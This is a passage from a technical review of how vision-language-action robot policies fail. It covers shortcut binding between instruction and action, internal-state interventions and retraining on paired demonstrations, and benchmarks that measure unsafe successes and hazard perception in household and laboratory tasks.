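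The benchmark's released code scored the new task but gave the policy the original instruction, so a policy that followed that instruction would have failed. This would have invalidated the last row. Chen and colleagues corrected the fault and checked one group of tasks with a scripted program that reads the target from the instruction and uses the simulator's true positions. The program succeeded in 90 of 100 episodes, compared with an 11% success rate for π0.5 on the same tasks, so the tasks were feasible.

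#### What the policies did instead

The researchers then ran π0.5 on 381 episodes with targeted changes. An annotator compared each recording with the original task, the requested task and the other tasks in the training data.

| What π0.5 did | Episodes | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the original task | 200 | 52 |
| Carried out another task from training | 59 | 15 |
| Combined parts of familiar tasks | 5 | 1 |
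| Followed the change, at least roughly | 101 | 27 |
| Moved without any recognisable aim | 16 | 4 |

The policy followed familiar behaviour in 69% of episodes (the first three rows), and GR00T-N1.7 did so in 73%. A second annotator labelled 117 of the π0.5 recordings and agreed with the first on whether the behaviour was familiar in 91% of them (kappa 0.78), which is good agreement for this kind of judgement.

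The 69% figure depends on which changes the researchers chose. In 90 of the episodes, they moved the target by only 10 cm or reworded a phrase about its location, so familiar behaviour could still be correct. Excluding these episodes raises the share to 87%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the policy would make this mistake in someone's kitchen.

The 59 episodes in the second row help explain the failures. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of an instruction at once, π0.5 carried out some other task from its training in 21 of 30 episodes. The instruction therefore had an effect, though the wrong one, whereas a policy that simply ignored language would have kept doing the original task, as the policies in LIBERO-CF mostly did. The researchers call π0.5's behavior instruction-action binding, meaning that the instruction triggers a familiar movement whether or not that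 movement suits the scene and the request.

The two accounts can be reconciled. Of the 59 cases, 44 come from the group of tasks that share one scene, where the scene can't identify the task and the policy has to rely on the instruction. Where each scene had its own task in training, the scene was enough. In both settings, the policy seems to choose among familiar movements using whichever cue was sufficient during training. Galanti and colleagues observed that π0.5 moved in almost the same way whatever they asked for, which fits the second setting.

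### Tracking the wrong object accurately

One set of episodes shows why the labels "grounding error" and "planning error" fit badly. The instruction stayed the same, and only the objects moved. When the researchers swapped the target with another object, π0.5 went to the target's old position in 25 of 30 episodes. When they shifted the target by 10 cm, it followed the target in 25 of 30. When they did both, placing a different object 10 cm from the target's old position, the gripper moved smoothly to that object and picked it up in all nine episodes.

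π0.5 must have used the images to locate the object, and did so accurately, because replaying stored coordinates would have closed the gripper on air 10 cm away. The steps it took (reach, grasp, lift, carry) were right for the instruction, so bad planning doesn't describe the mistake either. The policy chose the wrong object and then carried out every step correctly. Nine episodes is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval for the share starts at 70%.

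This can happen because of how the policy is trained. Suppose every demonstration of "pick up the milk" has the milk in the same spot. The rules "find the milk and pick it up" and "when told about milk, pick up whatever is in that spot" both fit these demonstrations. They get the same training score, so training does not favor the first. The rules lead to different actions when something else is in that spot.

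This is a grounding error by the definitions used here, because the robot linked the instruction to the wrong object. But it doesn't imply poor vision, and a better camera or detector probably wouldn't help. It also differs from the case of the white mug on the white counter, where the robot doesn't detect the object at all.

### Replacing a policy's internal state

Watching a robot can show which task it carried out, but not which part of the model determined the task. In π0.5, one part, built from a VLM, turns the images and the instruction into an internal state, and a second part uses that state to produce movements. Chen and colleagues looked for information about the chosen task in that state.

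They took 45 episodes in which π0.5 had carried out some other familiar task. For each, they kept the image fixed and computed the state that each of ten training instructions would have produced. In 34 episodes, the state closest to the actual one came from the instruction for the task the robot carried out. Guessing would identify the task in four or five episodes. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified it in 22, so the state contains more than similarity of wording.

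This is only a correlation, so they also intervened. While the robot worked on one task, they replaced its internal state at every step with the state from the start of another task, whose target was also in the scene. They tried all 50 possible pairs of tasks in one group, four times each.

| Out of 200 episodes | π0.5, state replaced | π0.5, own state kept | GR00T-N1.7, state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
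| Arm ended nearer the other task's object | 109 | 0 | 121 |
| Completed its own task | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Completed the other task | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is good evidence that the state influences where the arm goes. It amounts to closer to 50 independent observations than 200, because in 46 of the pairs all four of π0.5's episodes had the same outcome. Chance is still not a plausible explanation, because none of the control episodes were redirected.

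The last two rows limit what can be concluded from the experiment. The inserted state came from a single image and never changed, so the policy could no longer track changes in the scene. That could explain why it finished neither task, but not why the arm moved towards the other task's object. The experiment also doesn't meet the counterfactual test, because no replacement produced success and the inserted state wasn't a correction. It shows that the state affects where the arm moves, but not that a wrong state caused any particular failure.

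A test that treats the policy's state as a whole doesn't separate grounding from planning, because the state combines an image with an instruction. A smaller test comes closer by replacing only the instruction's part of the state or only the image's part. It used recorded images from a physical arm and checked whether the predicted movement switched to another target. Changing the instruction's part switched the target in about three-quarters of 48 pairs, and changing the image's part switched it in about a fifth. This fits the idea that the words select the movement and the images then adjust it, but nobody ran these predictions on the arm.

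### Training that removes the shortcut

If the shortcut comes from the demonstrations, training on different ones should remove it. Chen and colleagues created pairs of demonstrations that share an instruction but have scenes requiring different movements. They made most pairs by mirroring a LIBERO scene and its recorded path, then keeping the replays that succeeded. They trained π0.5 on these pairs, usually with both demonstrations in a pair in the same training update.

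Success with exchanged positions was 59%, up from 36% for a control that was trained for the same number of steps and also kept its language model frozen. Most of this gain came from the new demonstrations, since training on them without the pairing gave 56%. Success on different tasks rose less, from 21% to 28%. Using more of the original demonstrations did not help. With a quarter, half or all of them, the policy's success rate was at least 34 percentage points lower on both types of change than on the original tasks.

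The clearest result comes from a physical robot arm that put objects in a box. Each policy was trained on 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or spread across four.

| Successful episodes | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, trained in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| New positions | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The first policy failed 37 times at new positions, but the same arm and cameras succeeded 35 times once the demonstrations varied in the right way. An engineer who had seen only the failures might have bought a better camera or gripper.

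Retraining also helped with new destinations but not with new objects, which supports the diagnosis. When the researchers requested a new destination, the official policy still completed the original placement in 29 of 30 episodes, and the retrained one did so in only 3. When they requested a new object, the two policies behaved almost identically and kept picking up the bowl. Every instruction in that group of training tasks mentions the same bowl, so nothing in training required the policy to use the object's name.

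In one failed attempt, mirroring some scenes from front to back changed the required movement but left the camera's view much the same. A policy trained on these pairs of original and mirrored scenes succeeded in only 24% of the original tasks, compared with 94% without the pairs, because it had lost its shortcut and had no visible cue to use instead.

Even with the full method, the policy did far worse on tasks that need a new movement than on the original ones. On the 381 targeted episodes, familiar behaviour fell from 69% to 47%, but part of that drop may be due to other differences in how the two policies were trained.

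### Adding a perception module in front of the policy

Another approach adds a readable perception step without changing the VLA itself. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) studies requests for a particular person's belongings. The robot has about five photographs of the user's cup and must pick it out from two similar ones. A detector finds every cup in view, a second model compares them with the photographs, and a third tints the best match in the camera image and tracks it. The software also changes "my cup" in the request to "the red cup".

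A simulated robot running π0 was told to pick up the user's pen holder. It moved the right one in 11% of episodes and succeeded in 9%. With the tint, those rates rose to 89% and 60%. On a physical arm running π0.5, the tint raised success on pick-and-place tasks from 19% to 59%. Adding the tint resembles STOPWATCH's use of text about the scene, except that the tint comes from fallible models and the text comes from the simulator.

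An engineer can divide the failures again by checking whether the tint is on the right object. The table gives failures per 100 episodes, calculated from the shares of failures that Lee and colleagues report.

| Failures per 100 episodes | Simulated Google robot | Simulated WidowX arm | Simulated Franka arm, three cameras | Physical arm, three cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object tinted | 4.9 | 3.6 | – | – |
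| Different objects tinted in different views | – | – | 22.7 | 16.2 |
| Failed although the tint was right | 32.7 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| All failures | 37.6 | 16.6 | 38.4 | 31.9 |

With three cameras, the system chooses an object separately in each view, and conflicting choices cause about half or more of the failures. The obvious fix is to make the views agree on an object before tinting it, which requires no change to the policy.

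The third row is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues call these control failures, but a correct tint shows only that the added module worked. The policy may still reach for the wrong cup. On the Google robot, the published rates imply that the right object never moved in about 18 of 100 episodes, while the tint was wrong in only about 5. So in at least 13 of the 33 "control" failures, the robot never moved the right object. Some of these would be missed grasps, and others may be grounding errors inside the VLA, which the tint can't reveal.

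The tint also seems to affect more than the choice of object. In a task with a straw cup, π0 alone moved the right cup in 81% of episodes but succeeded in only 28%, about a third of those. With the tint, it moved the right cup in every episode and succeeded in 76%. Perhaps the policy acts more reliably when its instruction clearly matches something in the image, as with π0 and the spoon. Accidental contact is another possible explanation, because a robot that knocks the right cup while reaching for another still gets credit for moving it.

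### Whether the labels still apply

The term "grounding error" can still apply to a VLA if it describes what the robot did. If the instruction and the scene together identify one object and the robot goes to another, that is a grounding error, whatever happened inside the model. A simulator can detect this without human judgement. The measurement is convincing only if the scene contains a plausible alternative object and the researchers also report what the policy does with no instruction or a different one.

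"Planning error" is much harder to apply, because its definition assumes a correct account of the scene and the request, and a VLA produces no such account to check. In 33 of the 381 episodes, Chen and colleagues changed the verb in the instruction, and the policy still carried out the original task in 27 of them. The robot had the right object but did the wrong thing with it, so a labeller would probably call this a planning error. When they swapped two objects, the policy took the wrong one in most episodes, which is a grounding error. Both failures probably occur because the policy has tied a familiar movement to a familiar instruction. Counting them separately would suggest that they need different repairs, when they may be the same problem.

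Engineers need an extra check before they label a failed grasp a "control error". They can repeat the episode with the instruction wording used in training, and if the grasp then succeeds, the arm did not cause the original failure.

For a VLA, it is often more useful to label a failure by the change in the instruction or scene that the robot didn't respond to than to call it a grounding or planning error. A team can test labels such as "ignores the object's name" or "goes to the old position after a swap" by changing one thing at a time, and can use them to decide which demonstrations to collect next. These labels don't identify a faulty component, but a model trained end to end may have no separate component to repair.

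## Unsafe behaviour that success rates do not show

A robot that puts the mug in the rack has succeeded, even if its arm swept a glass off the counter on the way. An episode that meets its goal but breaks a safety condition is an unsafe success, and it raises the success rate as much as a safe one does. Failures all lower the success rate by the same amount, however much harm they do. A robot that freezes in front of the dishwasher wastes a few minutes, while one that loads the electric kettle and starts the machine could hurt someone.

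Several benchmarks from 2026 score safety separately from success. They measure how often robots do something dangerous, but mostly don't identify which type of error caused it.

### Checking safety over a whole episode

The final state of a scene can hide what happened earlier. If a robot drops a bottle, picks it up again and puts it in the cupboard, everything ends up in the right place. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, therefore check safety rules at every step of a simulated episode. Software reads the simulator's true state and decides whether simple statements hold, such as "the robot is holding an object". Formulas in temporal logic specify how these statements may follow one another. The rule for a stable grasp is

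□(ObjGrasped → (StableGrasp U ObjReleased))

Here □ means "at every step" and U means "until", so once the robot has grasped an object, the grasp must stay stable until the robot releases it. Ten such rules cover eight kinds of hazard, including collisions, contamination from raw food and reaching into a half-open drawer.

A small state machine tracks each rule. For the grasp rule, it starts in a waiting state, leaves that state when a grasp begins, and returns to it when the robot lets go. If the object slips before the robot lets go, the machine records a violation. Huang and colleagues reset the machine once the robot has recovered, whereas an ordinary monitor would stay in the violated state until the episode ended. The reset lets them count repeated violations and measure how long each one lasts.

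Five policies ran on 50 kitchen tasks from the simulator RoboCasa365, and seven policies ran on LIBERO, with 50 episodes per task. Each policy broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of its RoboCasa365 episodes, compared with 3% to 27% on LIBERO.

A robot that does more has more chances to break a rule, so Huang and colleagues also divide the number of violations by the number of events that activate a rule, such as a grasp or a release. Failed episodes had about 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per event as successful ones, which still had 0.007 to 0.041. Failed episodes also contained more of these events on tasks of similar complexity, partly because the robots kept retrying. A failed episode with three times as many violations per event and twice as many events would have six times as many violations as a successful one.

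The ratio combines all the rules, so part of it may reflect a different mix of events, such as more collisions and fewer releases in failed episodes. The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of task. In plating and serving, successful episodes had about 0.10 violations per event, compared with 0.06 for all episodes, so the robots often reached the goal by unsafe means.

### Four outcomes instead of two

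A robot's attempt at a task can end in safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used these four categories in 66 simulated scenarios with added hazards such as hot cookware. OpenVLA-OFT broke a safety limit in 29% of its failures. ACT, a policy trained to copy demonstrations, failed more often and broke a safety limit in 54% of its failures.

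*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the division to existing LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 tasks without changing the tasks or retraining the policies. Violations include contact forces above 200 N, moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm and tilting a carried object by more than 15°. A limit applies only where it makes sense, so the robot may tilt a wine bottle when the task is to put it in a rack.

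Fifteen LIBERO policies had success rates above 90%, yet 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, the nine policies broke a limit in 38% to 56% of their successful episodes. The table gives results for three of them, calculated from the published rates.

| RoboCasa-365 episodes (%) | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 22.5 | 20.9 | 44.2 |
| Unsafe success | 19.8 | 26.3 | 37.7 |
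| Safe failure | 28.7 | 19.8 | 5.9 |
| Unsafe failure | 29.0 | 33.0 | 12.2 |

GR00T-N1.5 succeeded about 5 points more often than π0.5, but all of that advantage came from unsafe successes. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate of the nine policies, at 82%, and was unsafe in half of its episodes, about as often as π0.5. It broke a limit in two-thirds of its failures, compared with half for π0.5. Lyu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, so a policy's success rate is a poor guide to how dangerous its failures are.

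Across 18,000 episodes on LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, Fan and colleagues found safety violations in 58% of failures and 22% of successes. The average violation rate for failures was similar on the two benchmarks, at 56% on LIBERO and 57% on RoboCasa-365, but for successes it was 19% on LIBERO and 46% on RoboCasa-365. Success on RoboCasa-365, the harder benchmark, is therefore only weak evidence that an episode was safe.

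#### How much a violation matters

A contact of 201 N and one of 500 N both break the 200 N limit. To separate them, Fan and colleagues give each violation a severity between 0 and 1. For a contact force F above the limit, it is

severity = min(1, (F − 200) / 200)

A force of 201 N has a severity of 0.005, and any force of 400 N or more has a severity of 1. An episode's severity is that of its worst violation, or 0 if the episode is safe. Of the nine policies, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes on RoboCasa-365, in 12% of its episodes, but the highest average severity. It failed often, and many of its failures were unsafe.

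These scores measure broken limits, which need not mean that anything was damaged. The 200 N limit comes from a standard for robots that work beside people, but the simulated kitchens contain no people. Raising it to 500 N lowers the share of unsafe successes on RoboCasa-365 from 46% to 26%, and lowering it to 100 N raises the share to 71%. In one task, moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every success by every policy broke a limit. That task may be impossible to do within the limits, in which case these violations don't show a fault in the policies.

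Unsafe successes also occur on physical robots. Fan and colleagues ran SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, 40 times on a low-cost arm and found that 4 of its 26 successes were unsafe (15%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 34%). One of the researchers labelled the videos, and the test checked only for disturbed objects and slipping grasps.

Training can reduce unsafe behaviour. The researchers built 607 pairs of successful episodes, each with one safe and one unsafe episode, and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe one. On 200 new episodes of LIBERO's spatial tasks, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% across three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The model could not have learned this preference from success labels, because both episodes in each pair had succeeded.

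### Robots that look safe because they do little

A robot that never moves breaks no rules about collisions or dropped objects, so inactivity could raise a policy's safety rate. Fan and colleagues checked for this by counting episodes in which the robot never touched anything. They found none in 70 of the 81 combinations of policy and task suite, and the highest share was 7.2%. Excluding these episodes changed the safety rate by at most 3.8 percentage points, so inactivity explains little of the safety results.

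The check misses a robot that brushes the counter once and then stalls. Huang and colleagues use a finer measure called coverage. They list the safety rules that a human demonstration of the task activates, then calculate the share that the robot also activates. A robot that stalls before its first grasp has low coverage, so a record without violations is little evidence of how safely it would have handled the object.

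They also tried telling a version of GR00T to be careful, with instructions that put safety above finishing the task.

| Instruction | Success (%) | Episodes with a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.9 | 71.8 |
| Short safety prompt | 26.4 | 69.4 |
| Long safety prompt | 6.9 | 65.1 |

The long prompt prevented most successes but few violations. At least 58% of the episodes with that prompt must have been unsafe failures, so the robot mostly failed without becoming cautious. The prompts were unlike anything in the policy's training, which may have disrupted its behaviour just as describing a spoon instead of naming it disrupted π0's grasps. The violation rates are higher than the 29% to 42% above partly because this test used unfamiliar kitchens and objects.

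### How failures differ on a physical arm

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four policies on a physical Franka arm that moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. A human operator, who did not know which policy was running, could press a safety stop. Each episode contains several pick-and-place operations, so the two columns below have different denominators and can't be added.

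| Policy | Operations that lost an item outside the workspace (%) | Episodes that ended in a safety stop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| ACT | 5.7 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 4.9 | 12.2 |

Every policy's most common problem was running out of time, which happened in 64% to 89% of episodes. ACT lost items most often but never needed a safety stop, while SmolVLA needed one in about an eighth of its episodes. A single failure rate would combine these problems with harmless delays, even though dropped batteries and an arm that someone has to stop would call for different precautions in a home.

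The safety-stop figures are uncertain because another table in the paper defines the rate in the same way but gives 18.6% for SmolVLA and 2.0% for ACT. SmolVLA is highest and ACT lowest in both sets of figures. Arkhangelskiy works for Positronic Robotics, the company behind the benchmark. The categories also don't identify the underlying error. A robot may lose a battery because it misjudged where the bin ends, which is a grounding error, or because its grip was weak, which is a control error.

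### Two robots that each fail 20 tasks

In an invented example, robots C and D each attempt 100 tasks and fail 20, so both have a success rate of 80%. Robot C stalls in 18 of its failures and handles the wrong object in 2. Robot D stalls in 2 and handles the wrong object in 18.

Suppose a stall costs $1 of someone's time, and handling the wrong object costs the same $1 but also has a 5% chance of causing $400 in damage. The expected cost of handling the wrong object is then $21.

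| Expected cost over 100 tasks | Robot C | Robot D |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 18 × $1 = $18 | 2 × $1 = $2 |
| Wrong object | 2 × $21 = $42 | 18 × $21 = $378 |
| All failures | $60 | $380 |

Robot D's failures cost more than six times as much as robot C's. The difference is 16 × (cost of a wrong object − cost of a stall), so D's failures cost more whenever handling the wrong object costs more than stalling. But this comparison leaves out the successes. If 20 of robot C's 80 successes were unsafe, at an expected cost of $16 each, they would add $320 and bring its total up to robot D's.

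Rare accidents are harder to account for. Suppose one wrong-object failure in 1,000 causes $1 million of harm, for instance by putting a cleaning product into food. That adds $1,000 to the expected cost of each such failure, far more than all its other costs combined. Yet there is a 98% chance that robot D's 18 wrong-object failures would include no such accident. A team could therefore measure the success rate accurately and record every breakage without seeing the kind of accident that adds most to the expected cost. The team would have to estimate that risk from the type of error and what the robot was handling.

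### The argument that grounding errors are silent

A robot's errors are more dangerous when nothing warns it to stop. Grounding errors may be more likely than planning or control errors to occur without such a warning. This claim is based on reasoning about how modular systems work, and the evidence for it is indirect.

Suppose a robot has to fill a dog's bowl with water, and its scene description lists a bottle of bleach as a bottle of water. The planner chooses that bottle. The system checks that the robot is holding a bottle of water before the pour, and that there is water in the bowl afterwards. Both checks pass because they rely on the scene description, which wrongly lists the bottle as water and, when updated after the pour, wrongly records water in the bowl.

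Other errors are easier to catch when the description is correct. If the plan has the robot pour before it picks up the bottle, the precondition check detects that the gripper is empty. If the bottle slips, the gripper closes further than it should. Both errors produce a state that differs from the expected one, so the robot can stop.

Some published results fit this argument. *UniManip* (2026), on a robot that reviews and corrects its own work, acknowledges that the review "cannot correct a persistent perception error", although it also can't make up for a missing grasp or a target beyond the arm's range. *I-FailSense* (2025) notes that a monitor can often detect control errors just by seeing that the robot is holding nothing, but must compare the scene with the instruction to detect a wrong object. The detector in *Guardian* likewise missed more plans with a wrong object than plans with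 missing or misordered steps.

A grounding error can also defeat a safeguard against another error. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) presents a way to plan movements so that a dropped object does less damage, for example by not carrying it over fragile things. The method assumes that the robot has correctly identified every object and its material. If the robot mistakes a glass for a plastic cup, a drop that the planner would otherwise have made harmless can still cause damage.

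#### A second view of the scene

Wrong-object errors can go unnoticed when all the checks share one description, but a monitor with its own view can catch them. In *FRAMES* (2026), a separate model uses several camera views of a humanoid robot to identify which object the robot has lifted, without receiving object names or positions. It caught all ten wrong-object grasps and accepted all ten correct ones. Ten is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate starts at 72%, but the result is enough to show that these errors can be detected.

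Control errors can be silent too. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) looked for failures among simulated episodes that the robot's own check had passed. In a task where a two-armed robot inserts a peg into a socket, a detector that used only joint movements caught 65% of the false successes, while one that used a camera image caught 94%. A joint-based check can miss a peg that sits just outside its socket, much as a text-based check can miss a misidentified bottle. The study covers only two tasks, with scripted movements and no sensor noise, so the joint-based detector would probably catch less than 65% on a real robot.

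Different sensors reveal different errors. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated failures with known causes and trained classifiers to identify each cause. When the robot could not find its target, a classifier using camera images identified the cause 91% of the time. When an object slipped from the gripper, the best image classifier was right 55% of the time, while one that used force data was right 99%. This gap is partly due to how they created the failures, because a weak grip or a heavy object looks normal on camera.

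These figures don't refute the argument, since a robot that can't find its target can already detect that something is wrong. They do show that whether an error is silent depends on the available sensors and checks as well as the error itself. They also show what a good classifier could detect, which may be much more than a robot's own model detects. Six VLMs given the same kinds of images did no better than always guessing the most common cause.

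#### Grounding errors that stop the robot

Many grounding errors are obvious and fairly harmless. *UniPlan* (2026), which combines a VLM with a search program, fails in about 16% of cases. In nearly half of those, the VLM recognises the objects but misreads their states, for example by leaving out a fact the planner needs. The search program then finds no solution, so the robot has no plan to carry out.

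The effect of a missed object depends on its role in the task. If the robot misses the mug it has to fetch, it has nothing to pick up, so it stops or keeps looking. If it misses a hand beside the mug, it can still carry out its plan, so it goes ahead. Success rates penalise the first error, which is safer, because the task fails, whereas the robot may well succeed after the second. Identifying the wrong object is more like missing the hand, because the robot still has something to act on.

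#### Valid plans that are dangerous

A planning error can also pass every check. Suppose the description correctly lists a metal fork in a bowl of soup, and the planner puts the bowl in the microwave and switches it on. The door is open when it needs to be, every object is within reach, no step contradicts the description, and the soup gets hot. Only a rule about metal in microwaves would stop the robot.

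*Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) lists "successful plans but wrong goal" as one of four types of failure in its two-armed robot system. Ordinary plan checks test whether the steps can be carried out, so a dangerous plan may pass them. The argument about silent errors is therefore strongest when comparing a misidentified object with a missing or misordered step. It gives little reason to think that grounding errors are more dangerous than plans that ignore a known hazard.

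### Comparing harm by type of error

None of these studies both labels each episode as a grounding, planning or control error and measures the harm it caused. Fan and colleagues measure severity but don't assign causes. Hu and colleagues cross-tabulate whether obstacles were named and whether the movement succeeded, but they don't grade how bad each failure was.

Lyu and colleagues come closest to showing which type of error does the most harm. They degraded the camera images while leaving the physical scene unchanged, and separately reworded the instructions. Before success had fully collapsed, poor images had already raised the cumulative safety cost, which adds up how far the robot goes into or past the margin around each safety limit. Worse visual input can therefore make a robot more dangerous while its success rate still looks tolerable. Ordinary rewording had little effect, although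 ambiguous and malicious instructions were clearly harmful. The experiment shows which inputs matter for safety, but it can't rank the types of error, because no common scale matches a darker image with a reworded sentence, and a VLA given a bad image may either choose the wrong object or move badly.

Researchers could make the missing comparison between grounding and planning errors in a simulator by correcting one error at a time, as CanTest does, and recording whether the safety violation disappears as well as whether the task succeeds. They would have to include successful episodes, because failure attribution examines only failures and so misses unsafe successes. If 20% of grounding errors and 10% of planning errors led to serious harm, they would need about 200 episodes with each type of error to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

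## Whether robots miss hazards through perception or through reasoning

A robot told to put an apple on a plate takes a stained plate from a cabinet and sets the apple on it. Three different errors could explain this, and all of them would look the same on video. The robot may have failed to detect the stain, which is a grounding error. It may have detected the stain but not inferred that a dirty plate contaminates food, or it may have inferred this and still left wiping the plate out of its plan. Both of these are planning errors.

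Researchers can separate these causes by giving a model more and more of the answer and checking which misses remain.

| What the model receives | Why it could still miss the hazard |
|---|---|
| Camera images | Overlooks it, doesn't recognise the danger, or doesn't act on it |
| A true description of the scene | Doesn't recognise the danger, or doesn't act on it |
| A true description and a statement of the danger | Doesn't act on it |

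### Telling a model what to make safe

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 simulated household tasks with 388 safety risks. The instructions are harmless, but the scene or the robot's own actions create a danger, as with the stained plate or a bottle of oil on a stove that the robot has to use. At each step the model receives five camera views and a list of the objects it can handle. It then picks one of 18 ready-made skills, so control errors cause few of the failures.

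Each risk has a safety condition and a trigger. About a quarter of the conditions must hold before a risky step (for example, the plate must be clean before food goes on it). The robot must meet the others afterwards, such as by turning off the stove after cooking. The robot succeeds safely only if it reaches the goal and meets every condition it triggered.

Lu and colleagues compared three prompts. One gave a general reminder to consider hazards, one told the model to identify the risks before planning, and one listed the safety conditions.

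| Model and prompt | Tasks completed (%) | Completed safely (%) | "Before" conditions met (%) | "After" conditions met (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general reminder | 81.3 | 33.8 | 16.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o, identify risks first | 53.8 | 33.8 | 44.8 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o, conditions listed | 76.3 | 67.5 | 94.1 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general reminder | 78.8 | 42.5 | 30.3 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, identify risks first | 75.0 | 52.5 | 62.9 | 84.9 |
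| Gemini 2.5 Pro, conditions listed | 66.3 | 58.8 | 100.0 | 89.0 |

With only the general reminder, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of tasks but only 33.8% safely. The rates for the commercial models are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests they were tested on 80 tasks rather than 161. If so, GPT-4o completed 65 tasks, 38 of them unsafely. It usually met the safety conditions when the prompt listed them. It met 91.2% of those it triggered, up from 61.5%, and its unsafe successes fell from 38 to 7.

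In a separate test, GPT-4o described the hazards it would need to consider in the starting scene and named 53.3% of them. Lu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck lies in perceiving and being aware of risks, but this treats two different causes as one.

Listing the conditions in the prompt can't distinguish perception failures from reasoning failures, because the list compensates for both. If the prompt says the plate must not be stained, the robot can wipe it without having seen the stain or knowing why stains matter. The list also reveals what the benchmark counts as a hazard. An open cabinet door counts because someone could bump into it, but a model might see the door clearly without thinking of it as dangerous.

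The prompt to identify risks first is more informative, since it added nothing to the images. With it, GPT-4o met 44.8% of the "before" conditions, up from 16.7%, which suggests that many of its earlier misses were not failures of perception. But it also completed 22 fewer tasks, so it triggered a different set of conditions. Qwen2.5-VL-32B shows how much this matters. When the prompt listed the "before" conditions, it met every one it triggered but completed fewer than 2% of its tasks.

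### Boxes, captions and newer models

Lu and colleagues also tried to improve the models' perception by drawing boxes around the visible objects. This raised the share of hazards that models could name by 13.5 percentage points on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's share rose from 47.8% to 65.7%. The prompt already listed the objects, so the boxes mainly added their positions. This improvement is decent evidence of a perception problem, although boxes may also draw attention to objects that the model would otherwise have detected but ignored.

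GPT-4o and most of the other models named fewer hazards when given captions they had written themselves. This isn't surprising, because a model that overlooks a stain will leave it out of its caption. An accurate description of the starting scene did raise safe success, but Lu and colleagues suspect that it gave hints, since mentioning stains on a plate singles out the detail that matters.

All the models in these tests are old. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (Sima, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on the same benchmark, both with the ordinary prompt and with safety tips and an instruction to reason about safety at every step.

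| Completed safely (%) | Ordinary prompt | Safety reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.3 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.8 | 46.0 |

With the ordinary prompt, the newer models were no safer than GPT-4o, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 88% of its tasks. The instruction to reason about safety improved their safety much more than it improved GPT-4o's. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer current either, but their results suggest that better models can have more knowledge of hazards without using it unprompted.

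### The same laboratory as a picture and as text

In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested models' sight and knowledge separately by presenting the same scenes in different forms. GPT-5 turned written laboratory scenarios into scene graphs, and an image generator drew a picture from each graph. Of the 1,207 pictures in the final set, 37% show a definite safety failure, such as a chemical spill or missing eye protection. The models had to classify each scene as hazardous or not.

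In the graphs, every object has a state, such as "open", and a hazard label, such as "flammable". One graph describes a glass container of diethyl ether on an open shelf near a sunny window, with the ether labeled as flammable and sensitive to ultraviolet light. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the graphs without the hazard labels. This version still places the ether in sunlight, but the model has to rely on its own knowledge of why that is dangerous. If the model succeeds with this version but fails with the picture, the problem is its perception rather than a lack of knowledge about the hazard.

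The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of a model's alarms that are correct) and recall R (the share of hazardous scenes it catches) as 2PR / (P + R).

| F1 score | Picture | Graph with hazard labels | Graph without hazard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
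| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Six of the seven models did at least as well without the hazard labels as with them. The labels mostly caused false alarms, because a beaker labelled "breakable" isn't necessarily broken. Only LLaVA-NeXT, the weakest model, seems to have needed them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 95% of the hazardous scenes from graphs without labels, so it apparently knew what makes such scenes dangerous, but it caught only 47% from pictures.

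Some of that gap has other causes. The graphs listed only the key objects, so the model didn't have to find the relevant detail in a cluttered room. They also kept the objects' states, and labeling a glove "torn" nearly identifies the violation. The instructions also differed. With pictures, the prompt told models to judge only by what was clearly visible and infer nothing further, which would make them less likely to report a hazard.

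But the hesitant prompt can't explain everything. Chakraborty and colleagues also gave models the picture and the unlabelled graph together, again telling them to rely on what was visible and use the graph only as confirmation. Claude's score still rose from 0.62 to 0.86.

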